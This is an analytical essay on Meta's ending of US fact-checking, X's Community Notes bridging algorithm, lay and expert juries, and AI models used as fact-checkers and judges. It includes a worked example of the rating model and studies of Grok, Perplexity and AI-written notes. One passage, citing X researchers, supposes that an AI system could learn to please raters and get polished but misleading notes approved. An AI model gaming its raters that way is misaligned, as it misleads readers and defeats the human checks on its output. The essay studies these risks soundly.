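Google had already pulled back in Europe. The EU's voluntary code on disinformation let companies choose which commitments to accept. In January 2025 Google told the European Commission that it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the Digital Services Act that July. Twitter, now X, had left the code altogether in 2023.

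The Digital Services Act leaves platforms some room to do this. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps against them, as Lacourt (2025) explains in *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*. The articles of the Act she cites do not name fact-checking as a required step, so a platform can argue that another measure meets the requirement. But it would have to defend that argument to a regulator, and the Commission has said that Meta should assess the risks before it ends its European programme.

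### Why the American programme broke down

Zuckerberg blamed poor work by the fact-checkers, and Meta's partners certainly made mistakes. Science Feedback, which checks scientific claims, labelled a Reason article as false information, then admitted the error and apologised after the writer complained. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported on another dispute, over a video that lost much of its audience after a fact-checker rated it. The disagreement was partly about whether a line in the video was a factual claim or a joke.

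Two cases cannot show how common such errors were. XYZ cites an error rate of about 3.15% for Facebook's cuts in visibility after fact-checks in the EU. This figure probably counts only reported mistakes, so the true rate may be higher. But Zuckerberg offered no evidence of bias, although Meta could have checked how often appeals against each fact-checking partner succeeded and whether conservatives won more of them. In 2021, Meta had boasted that 63% of people who had seen its warnings thought it applied them fairly.

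Meta's other decisions also count against this explanation. Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?* reports that Lead Stories had signed a new contract for 2025 about two weeks before the announcement. If a few partners had done biased work, Meta could have dropped them. Instead, it ended the programme for all ten US partners and kept similar programmes elsewhere under the same rating system.

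Political pressure explains the timing and the geography much better. Trump had accused Zuckerberg of interfering in the 2020 election, and in 2024 he threatened to imprison him. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that weeks before the announcement, the incoming head of the Federal Communications Commission accused Meta in a letter of taking part in a "censorship cartel". Michigan Public cites a New York Times report that Zuckerberg decided on the overhaul after meeting Trump in late November. Trump said "Probably, yeah" when asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats.

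Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, said the decision looked like "buckling to political pressure", though he was speaking for himself. The continued checks in Europe also fit this explanation, because Meta faces legal pressure in the opposite direction there.

None of this proves why Zuckerberg made the change. He had given a speech on free expression five years earlier, and he said Joe Biden's White House had pressed Meta to take down information during the pandemic. Meta had also begun to weaken the programme before Trump's victory by letting users opt out of having debunked posts reduced in their own feeds, according to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. Some people outside Meta supported the change on its merits. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025) of the libertarian Cato Institute praised it as good for free speech.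 EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed moves towards free expression but said fact-checking could be a way to address falsehoods without censorship. Zuckerberg may have already wanted to make the change, and Trump's victory may have made it profitable.

The programme's design made it vulnerable to this pressure. Ratings triggered penalties, so critics could describe a published article about evidence as censorship, and fact-checkers took the blame for penalties that Meta had chosen. Meta was also the only client for this work on its platforms, so nobody could overrule it when it wanted to stop.

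The penalties were probably the less important weakness. The accusations of censorship continued after users could switch off the cuts in reach, and Google removed its summaries even though they carried no penalty. Meta's penalties lasted for eight years and continue in Europe, so they cannot explain why the American programme ended in January 2025. The evidence best fits the explanation that political pressure prompted the decision and succeeded because one company could end the contract.

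### Penalties, appeals and payers for an AI evaluator

Organisations that test chatbots could soon face the same problem if a government barred low-scoring systems from its contracts or an app store ranked them lower. An evaluator should publish its verdicts under its own name, and require the client to announce any penalty as the client's own decision and publish the rules for imposing it. The evaluator should also tell the client how often its verdicts are wrong. If 3% of the fact-checks behind Meta's European labels in late 2024 had been mistaken, and each had been applied to an average number of posts, about 800,000 Facebook posts would have carried a mistaken label.

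Verdicts may do much of their work without penalties. Meta reported that 46% of Instagram users and 47% of Facebook users in the EU who started to share fact-checked content stopped after a warning, though some would presumably have changed their minds anyway. A better test comes from researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, one of whom worked as a fact-checker at AFP for 18 months. They collected data on 944 false stories and compared those that AFP checked with similar ones that it left alone. Fact-checking reduced the stories' reach, and part of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour instead of Meta's algorithm, as Indicator reports. The comparison is imperfect because AFP skipped some stories for lack of firm evidence, and those might have spread differently in any case. (Indicator's writer helped to launch Meta's programme when he ran the IFCN.)

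If a client insists on penalties, it should base them on a chatbot's error rate over many questions, with an allowance for chance. If a chatbot gets 8% of 500 answers wrong, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so a rule that penalised any chatbot above 7% would often penalise chatbots for chance results. A penalty for a single answer makes sense only if the falsehood is serious and a second rater has independently confirmed it.

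Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original verdict. Meta usually sent them back to the same fact-checker, who had the relevant expertise but also a reason to defend the rating. An evaluator should never reject an appeal because its staff were slow. When an appeal succeeds, the evaluator should correct every copy of the verdict, including any that a client has stored. It should also publish how often appeals succeed.

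The evaluator can also suspend penalties while it considers an appeal. Meta had a reason not to do this, since a viral post may reach most of its readers within days and an author could appeal just to gain time. A chatbot will probably keep giving the same wrong answer for months, so a two-week delay matters less. But if the error is urgent, such as a false voting deadline in the last week of a campaign, the evaluator should publish a warning at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

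Relying on one payer is harder to fix. Vera Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* reports that Glenn Kessler, formerly of the Washington Post's Fact Checker, warned fact-checkers against depending on "the whims of one entity". An evaluator with a $2 million budget that gets 45% of its income from one client loses $900,000 a year if that client leaves. It could cap each payer's share at 25%, which would limit the loss to $500,000, and a reserve equal to three months' spending would cover that for a year. A small evaluator may have to start with one large funder. If so, it should at least negotiate a year's paid notice and refuse any agreement that keeps the amount secret.

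Adding payers helps less if they all leave together. Logically Facts had two platforms as clients and lost both. When applying the cap, an evaluator should therefore count all payers that face the same political pressure as a single payer. It should also look for payers whose money does not depend on the same government's goodwill, such as subscribers or foundations in several countries.

The contract should also pay for outsiders to recheck a sample of verdicts every year. A client could still leave and allege bias, but the evaluator could answer with a published record of its errors.

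## Can raters from opposing parties do the judging?

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system that X had started as Birdwatch in January 2021. On X, a note needs support from raters who usually disagree, a rule researchers call bridging. Many readers in both parties accept the notes that pass, but many false political claims never get one. An AI evaluator could reduce that problem by choosing its raters at random instead of relying on volunteers.

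### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, 84% of a note's ratings had to be positive, so a group that supplied most of the raters could push its own notes through. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that they had developed at Twitter. Their software predicts each rating from four parts:

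predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The software infers the positions, which lie on an axis of disagreement, from past ratings without knowing anyone's party. The product of the rater's and the note's positions raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term captures the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint cannot explain. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if this term reached 0.40.

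Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (so their rater terms are 0), and every rater sits at either −1 or +1 on the axis. Two notes each receive 100 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −1 who found it helpful | 90 of 90 | 38 of 50 |
| Raters at +1 who found it helpful | 0 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Positive share of all ratings | 90% | 73% |
| Note's position | −0.50 | −0.03 |
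| Note term | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the software must predict 1 for raters on one side and 0 for raters on the other. A note term of 0.2 and a position of −0.5 give those predictions, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The software therefore attributes most of Note A's popularity to its viewpoint. Fewer raters liked Note B, but they came from both sides, so the software attributes most of its popularity to the note term. The old 84% rule would have shown Note A but not Note B.

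The example leaves out a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for note terms as for positions, so the software explains a rating by viewpoint when it can. If only the raters at −1 had judged Note A, its note term would have reached at most about 0.12, even though they all praised it.

The software also runs twice. After the first run, it removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time and those who had written too many unhelpful notes. In 2022, these filters removed about half of the raters. They make it harder for careless or hostile people to influence the results, but they may also exclude someone who was right about several notes that most others misjudged.

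### Do readers accept the notes?

Wojcik and colleagues showed misleading posts to a sample of Twitter users in April 2022, adding notes to the posts for a randomly chosen group. People who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

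In an earlier round of the survey, notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement with misleading posts by 22%, while notes chosen by bridging reduced it by 41%. Readers also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

Notes also reduce the spread of misleading posts. In a test on Twitter, the company hid notes from some users, and those who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than those who couldn't. Twitter's staff were evaluating their own product, but Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that a later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also found fewer retweets and likes on posts with visible notes.

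Readers appear to trust community notes more than expert warnings that give no explanation. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw a label saying that expert fact-checkers had found a post misleading, some saw the same label attributed to community fact-checkers, and some saw a real community note from X explaining the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert label, 0.57 for the community label and 0.63 for the note.

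The note's advantage seems to come from its explanation, since people trusted experts slightly more than the community when neither gave a reason. The experiment did not test explanations written by experts, so it does not show that people trust notes more than ordinary fact-checks, which also give reasons. *Trust the crowd*, a 2026 study, found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation about as much as expert ones did.

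Trust in notes also differed by party, averaging 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters. Replacing an expert label with a note raised trust on both sides, but more among Biden supporters. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 percentage points, when Trump supporters read a note about a misleading post that favored their side.

### Why most notes never appear

Few notes pass the test. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of all 1.76 million notes that X had released by March 2025, which found that more than 90% never reached the public. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% of about 2.2 million notes were visible.

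Most Community Notes that X doesn't display never received a final verdict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of those written by humans. Of the human notes that got a final verdict, 68.5% passed, which implies that only about 13% of human notes got one. The rest had too few ratings, or a separate filter stopped them because their support came mainly from one side. Some of these notes would have added little, since nearly a fifth of human notes argue that the post is not misleading.

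X displays political notes less often than other notes. It displayed only 5.7% of the political notes written by humans. *The trust-consensus paradox*, an ISD study by de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), reviewed the 25 notes with the most votes in data from around the 2024 American election. ISD's analysts considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. Some of the posts left without a published note falsely claimed that the 2020 election was stolen. Analysts with different politics might have approved a slightly different list, but the evidence against the stolen-election claim is not in doubt.

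Notes also tend to arrive late. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its note, by which time many readers have already seen the post. They also looked at 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in autumn 2024, which together had more than 111 million views. Only five had a visible note, and the median delay for those was 46 hours.

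Volunteer raters can also be organized against a note. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers asked for votes against a note on a post claiming that one of the hurricanes was manufactured. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Volunteers can also lose interest. By October 2025 almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written a note, but Indicator saw signs of fatigue. Requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X introduced its chatbot Grok as a fact-checker, though Indicator notes that this does not prove Grok was the cause.

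Notes do not entirely replace professional fact-checkers, because some note writers depend on fact-checkers' work. AI systems wrote about half of the notes rated helpful in May 2026, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. They often cite Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact, as well as news agencies, while human writers more often link to other pages on X. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that raters prefer notes that cite unbiased sources, so the choice of source also affects whether a note passes. If fact-checking organisations closed, note writers would lose some of their best evidence.

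Meta's version is harder to evaluate. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. But a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025) pointed out that neither Meta nor TikTok, which has a similar feature called Footnotes, had published its own algorithm or its contributors' ratings. X publishes both. Without the ratings, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's raters reject a note because it is poor or because one side dislikes it.

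### Politically balanced crowds

An evaluator can recruit raters instead of waiting for volunteers. Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers assess 207 news articles, and the fact-checkers often disagreed. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 20 randomly assigned articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings of equal numbers of people from each side of politics.

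When lay people could see who had published an article, the scores from a crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62, so Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can do about as well as a professional.

This comparison is a little generous to the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is easier to match than a single fact-checker. We would expect a fourth fact-checker similar to the first three to have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. The crowd of 22 was therefore probably somewhat worse than one professional, though it did no research and cost much less.

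Crowds were also less reliable when the fact-checkers disagreed. A crowd of 26, asked to classify articles as true or not true, correctly classified 82.6% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74.2% of the others. An arbiter should not publish verdicts if about one in six is wrong even on the clearer articles, but it might get better verdicts by giving the crowd the relevant court ruling or official record.

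Averaging can settle more disputes than bridging. If 90% of one party's raters and 30% of the other's call a claim false, a balanced average gives 60%, enough for a majority verdict, while bridging would give no verdict. With averaging, though, half the audience may notice that its own side voted the other way.

### When do people accept a jury of lay people?

Crowds can also lend a verdict legitimacy. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a survey of 3,000 Americans. Participants read descriptions of imaginary juries that decided whether online posts were harmfully misleading. The descriptions varied in who sat on the jury, how many members it had, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed the posts. Participants were asked to imagine that they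 disagreed with the jury's decision, then rated the jury on measures including trustworthiness, fairness and whether it should have the authority to decide.

These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |
| 30 nationally representative lay people, with test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
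| 30 politically balanced lay people, with test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers, without discussion | 4.14 |
| Three journalists, without discussion | 3.72 |
| Three politically balanced lay people, without test or discussion | 3.61 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |

A lay jury could therefore match experts who worked separately, but political balance alone was not enough. The knowledge test, discussion and a larger jury each helped, though juries of 30 did better than juries of three and as well as juries of 3,000. Experts who discussed the posts still had a slightly higher average rating than the best lay juries, but participants who had to choose between two juries picked each about as often. The head of the social media company did about as badly as a coin flip.

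Republicans considered the best lay juries more legitimate than experts who discussed the posts, while Democrats preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally. An arbiter that uses only one kind of judge will disappoint one party's supporters, so there is good reason to combine the two.

Participants never saw a real decision, and people may be less tolerant of a jury once it has ruled against their party. In Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), Martel says that people are likely to trust community notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable.

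Discussion may make a jury more legitimate without making it more accurate, because jurors can copy a confident member's mistake. An evaluator can limit this copying, as with professional raters, by recording each juror's verdict before discussion starts.

### Asking both parties about a chatbot's slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have already used members of the public to judge chatbots. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans made 180,126 pairwise comparisons of the answers, about 18 per person. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer said that raters chose which answer was more biased, or said that both or neither were, and gave the direction of any bias.

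*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they saw as close to neutral on average. Models from xAI came second, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, had promised a politically neutral product.

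Individual models differed considerably. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where 0 is neutral and negative numbers indicate a lean towards the Democrats. Raters saw it as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 topics and as neutral on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw it as leaning towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and as neutral on 21. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning of the major models in a later round, in the summer of 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging today's chatbots.

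The Democrats' answers are the most persuasive part of the study, because Democrats have less reason to complain about answers that lean their way. Republicans who see left-wing bias in a chatbot may be expressing a general suspicion of technology companies. In the summer round, Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models. Members of both parties also considered unslanted answers better than answers that favoured their own side.

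The method suits questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw its answer as left-leaning. An evaluator could report that an answer leans left or right only when most raters from each party agree on the direction.

However, perceived slant is a poor test of factual answers. Hall told Harrison that users may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Perceived slant can also shift with public opinion. If Republicans and Democrats both moved right on immigration, the same answer would appear further left than before.

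### When agreement and truth come apart

Raters who usually disagree can make the same mistake. Few voters in either party are likely to know about the August 2025 ruling on undated ballots in Pennsylvania. A balanced panel that judged from memory could easily approve the chatbots' outdated answer, and its approval would make the error more credible. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, also warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that how helpful raters find a note may not perfectly match how accurate it is. An AI system that learned to please raters could get polished but misleading notes approved.

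Disagreement causes the opposite problem, because a true verdict can fail when one side has a strong reason to reject it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that bridging might work well only on trivial topics. That has not happened, since roughly half of the displayed notes in ISD's data concerned politics, health and other serious news. But political notes are less likely than others to appear, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that displaying more notes on controversial subjects would reduce trust in the whole system.

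Volunteers may make the problem look worse than it is. People who choose to rate a note about a stolen election probably care more about it than most voters do, and some come because an influencer sent them. Allen and colleagues chose their raters and assigned the articles at random, and their crowds classified political articles about as well as others. Random assignment also ensures that every answer gets enough ratings. But it cannot remove sincere disagreement, so a random panel may still split over the 2020 election.

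Bridging might therefore work better as a check on experts than as a replacement for them. Experts would research each answer and write a verdict, and a balanced panel would read the evidence and either endorse or veto the verdict, but could not write its own. To publish a partisan verdict, experts would have to persuade some people from the other side.

However, a veto can also block correct verdicts. Suppose experts mark 100 answers as wrong and are mistaken about five of them. If the panel endorses 60% of the correct verdicts and 20% of the mistaken ones, the evaluator publishes 57 correct verdicts and one mistaken one. Its error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, but 38 correct verdicts go unpublished.

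The missing verdicts could also mislead readers about the chatbot's slant. A chatbot might make 40 errors that help party A and 40 that help party B, all of which the experts catch. Suppose each party's raters endorse every verdict that hurts the other side, but A's raters endorse 90% of the verdicts that hurt their own side and B's endorse only 50%. Readers would then see 36 errors in favour of A and 20 in favour of B. They would conclude that the chatbot favours A, when the gap comes from B's raters being less willing to endorse verdicts against their own party.

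The panel should therefore decide whether a verdict receives a mark of cross-party approval, and the evaluator should publish the experts' verdict with or without the mark. Readers could then see which verdicts majorities of both parties' raters had endorsed and which ones most of one party's raters had rejected. Panel members who reject a verdict should have to identify a problem, such as a misread answer or an outdated source, and the experts should either correct the verdict or reply in public. The evaluator should keep its drafts private until the panel has voted. In October 2025, a false draft note about a protest video spread through screenshots even though X's raters never approved it, and Senator Ted Cruz used it in a post that he later deleted.

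The panel should also review some of the answers that experts marked correct, because a panel that only vetoes accusations can't catch falsehoods the experts missed. This need not cost much. If experts mark 24 of 300 answers wrong, each of 30 panelists could review those 24 and another 24 that were marked correct. At five minutes per answer, the reviews would take 120 hours in total and cost $2,400 at $20 an hour.

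The mark of approval is meaningful only to the extent that the panel can tell good verdicts from bad ones. An evaluator can test this by secretly including some verdicts known to be wrong, half of them harmful to one party and half to the other. If raters endorse correct verdicts against their own side much more often than these planted errors, their approval is evidence of accuracy. If they reject both equally often, the vote mainly measures party loyalty, and the evaluator should stop presenting it as a check on the experts.

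## Can an AI system do the judging?

An AI model can attempt in a minute the judging that takes a panel of experts and voters days. Some evaluators, including Forum AI for NewsBench, already use AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. But the companies with the best models also sell chatbots, so an arbiter that relies on one of those models lets a company judge itself and its rivals. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness had this weakness, because a Claude model graded the answers of Claude and its competitors.

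### Speed, cost and equal treatment

On X, Grok typically replies to a request to check a post within 59 seconds, according to Wack and Warren. When the post also received a community note, the note usually appeared more than seven hours after the first request. Professional fact-checkers took about four days to publish their first checks of the 2022 election rumours.

AI checks are also cheap. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes chatbots built to search the web for evidence about headlines. The searches cost about 6 cents per headline, and the model added little to that. Two human raters would cost $30 per answer at the rates assumed earlier for a recheck.

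Giving an AI judge the same instructions for every claim doesn't guarantee equal treatment. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts in an analysis of about 130,000 posts on X. In a more controlled test, described in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) sent 800 claims to seven commercial models and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to vice-president of a logistics company. None of the models showed more doubt about claims from people with lower-status jobs.

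All seven did become more suspicious when the poster's profile mentioned two earlier posts rated false. Six of them raised their estimate that the claim was false by 1.3 to 7.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the seventh differently. This may be reasonable if past falsehoods predict new ones, but it also makes a judge more likely to reject a true claim from the same person.

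AlDahoul and Zaki also found that the public training recipe Tülu 3 made two open models slightly more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs. Meta's own training did not have this effect when applied to the same starting model as one of the two. An evaluator should therefore repeat such tests for every judge it uses, and remove the names of speakers and chatbots before grading.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

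*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of AI fact-checking in public use. It covers requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own account on X. Its figures have changed between versions. The latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren. The February version counted about 1.67 million. The figures below come from the February version unless stated otherwise.

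Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity, according to Rand. Supporters of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. So Grok often ruled against the party most of its partisan users supported. Users chose which posts to ask about, though, so the ratings don't measure how often each party's supporters post falsehoods.

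The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A user who distrusted one bot's verdict could often get a different one by asking the other.

The bots' agreement with professional fact-checkers changed more than any other result between the February and September versions. In the February version, which compared them on 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. In the September version, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A gap of 1.4 points on so few posts could easily be chance.

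The newer figures suggest that Grok-3 agreed with professionals about as well as they agreed with one another. But the figures don't show that it was equally accurate, because its errors might lean towards one party while the professionals' did not. Grok also did little to help readers check its verdicts. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

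### When readers know a bot's politics

Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. These made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Rand describes the pattern as an early sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees".

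He and colleagues found much less division in two experiments with 705 Americans. They configured GPT-5.1 as a left-leaning bot and a right-leaning one, each with its own list of news sources and an instruction to reflect that side's outlook. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a bot, and rated it again. They used both bots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

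| Average change in trust | Both bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot correct | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot correct | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People learn from a bot on the other political side, although they prefer one on their own. Whether participants thought the bot shared their politics made no detectable difference for false headlines. For true headlines that suited the other party, trust rose less when the bot also seemed to belong to that party, but only in the first experiment. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

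The bottom half of the table is more worrying, because participants also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. (No group rated the headlines twice without a bot's help, so some participants may have changed their ratings to go along with the experiment.) The bots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot and the type of headline. Older systems could be far worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT called only 15% of true headlines true, as He and colleagues note.

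The bots in He and colleagues' study had no public reputation, which may explain why their politics mattered less than Grok's name. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether attacking a bot's reputation makes it less persuasive. In conversations with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no message about bias, and by 0.86 among those who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning reduced the effect by 28%, and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their response to it.

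A well-known AI model used as a judge brings a political reputation that the arbiter cannot control. Hiding the model's name would be worse, because someone would probably discover it. The arbiter should name the model in its published methods but present the verdicts as its own.

### AI-written notes in the field

AI systems can also write fact-checks for people to judge. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a system on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, including sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. More than 42,000 of X's volunteer raters gave 108,169 ratings.

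Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher than the human notes on average. On a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), Li and Bakker estimate the advantage at about 0.10 among centrists and on the left, but only 0.01 on the right. Their main model also implies that raters far to the right preferred the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were tied in 71.0% of comparisons, favoured the AI note in 15.8% and favoured the human note in 13.2%.

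Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and less likely to call the notes argumentative or biased. But they were also more likely to consider an AI note unnecessary, partly because the system sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. X lets AI systems write notes on a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. X's bridging rule gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

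This is good evidence that an AI system can draft explanations that many partisans accept. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because raters judged helpfulness and nobody independently checked whether the notes were right. An arbiter could use AI for the first draft and leave the verdict to people who have read the sources.

### Predicting PolitiFact's verdicts

Professional verdicts offer a more direct test. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's rating, on its six-point scale, for more than 6,000 claims. They measured performance with the F1 score, which they calculated for each rating and then averaged:

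F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the rating Half True, precision is the share of the model's Half True verdicts that match PolitiFact's. Recall is the share of the claims PolitiFact rated Half True that the model also rated Half True. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among the six ratings would score about 0.17.

Without search or other help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning before the answer added 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but it lowered the scores of Google's models. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score reached 0.90.

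The tested models include GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 from Google, Llama 3.2 from Meta, and V3 and R1 from DeepSeek. The newest dates from March 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The high scores need even more caution, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The correct summary was among the top six results for 98% of claims, so a model mostly had to find the answer and copy it. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since between 44% and 59% of the search-enabled GPT models' answers linked to the PolitiFact article containing the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, which may be true, but supplying the original records without anyone's verdict would be a better test.

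### What an AI judge inherits from fact-checkers

An AI judge that learns from PolitiFact's verdicts, or looks them up, will repeat PolitiFact's mistakes. It also depends on someone doing the research first. Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its fact-checks. After publication, one Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about AI-generated images of Earth, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

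An AI judge trained on fact-checkers' verdicts is also affected by which claims they chose to check. Suppose 90% of the claims in the training data are false, and the judge learns to apply that rate to new claims. It is then given evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. By its calculation, the odds that the claim is false are 9 to 1 before the evidence and 9 to 4 after it, or a 69% chance. But if only 10% of a chatbot's answers are false, the same evidence should reduce the chance that an answer is false to under 3%.

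Newer models may have a similar problem. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 mini scored claims checked by PolitiFact for how misleading they were. False claims averaged 0.92, and true ones still averaged 0.66. The test had only 67 true claims, and PolitiFact tends to check statements that sound doubtful, so the scores don't prove that the model had learned to expect falsehood. Even so, they are a good reason for an evaluator to test its judge on plenty of correct answers.

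PolitiFact has given its worst ratings mostly to Republicans, so an AI judge trained on its ratings could also learn to treat a Republican speaker, or a typical Republican phrase, as evidence of falsehood. Removing speakers' names would not remove the phrases. Developers can train the judge on equal numbers of true and false claims from each party, then compare how often it rejects true claims that help each party.

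### When the chatbot knows more than its judge

A judge can also know less than the system it grades. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly, and a human rater working from memory gets 85% right. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 81.5% of the questions, and the rater will mark the chatbot wrong on the other 18.5%. In about three-quarters of those cases, the mistake is the rater's. The same rater would give a chatbot that was right 99% of the time a score of 84.3%, only slightly higher, even though it made a fifth as many mistakes.

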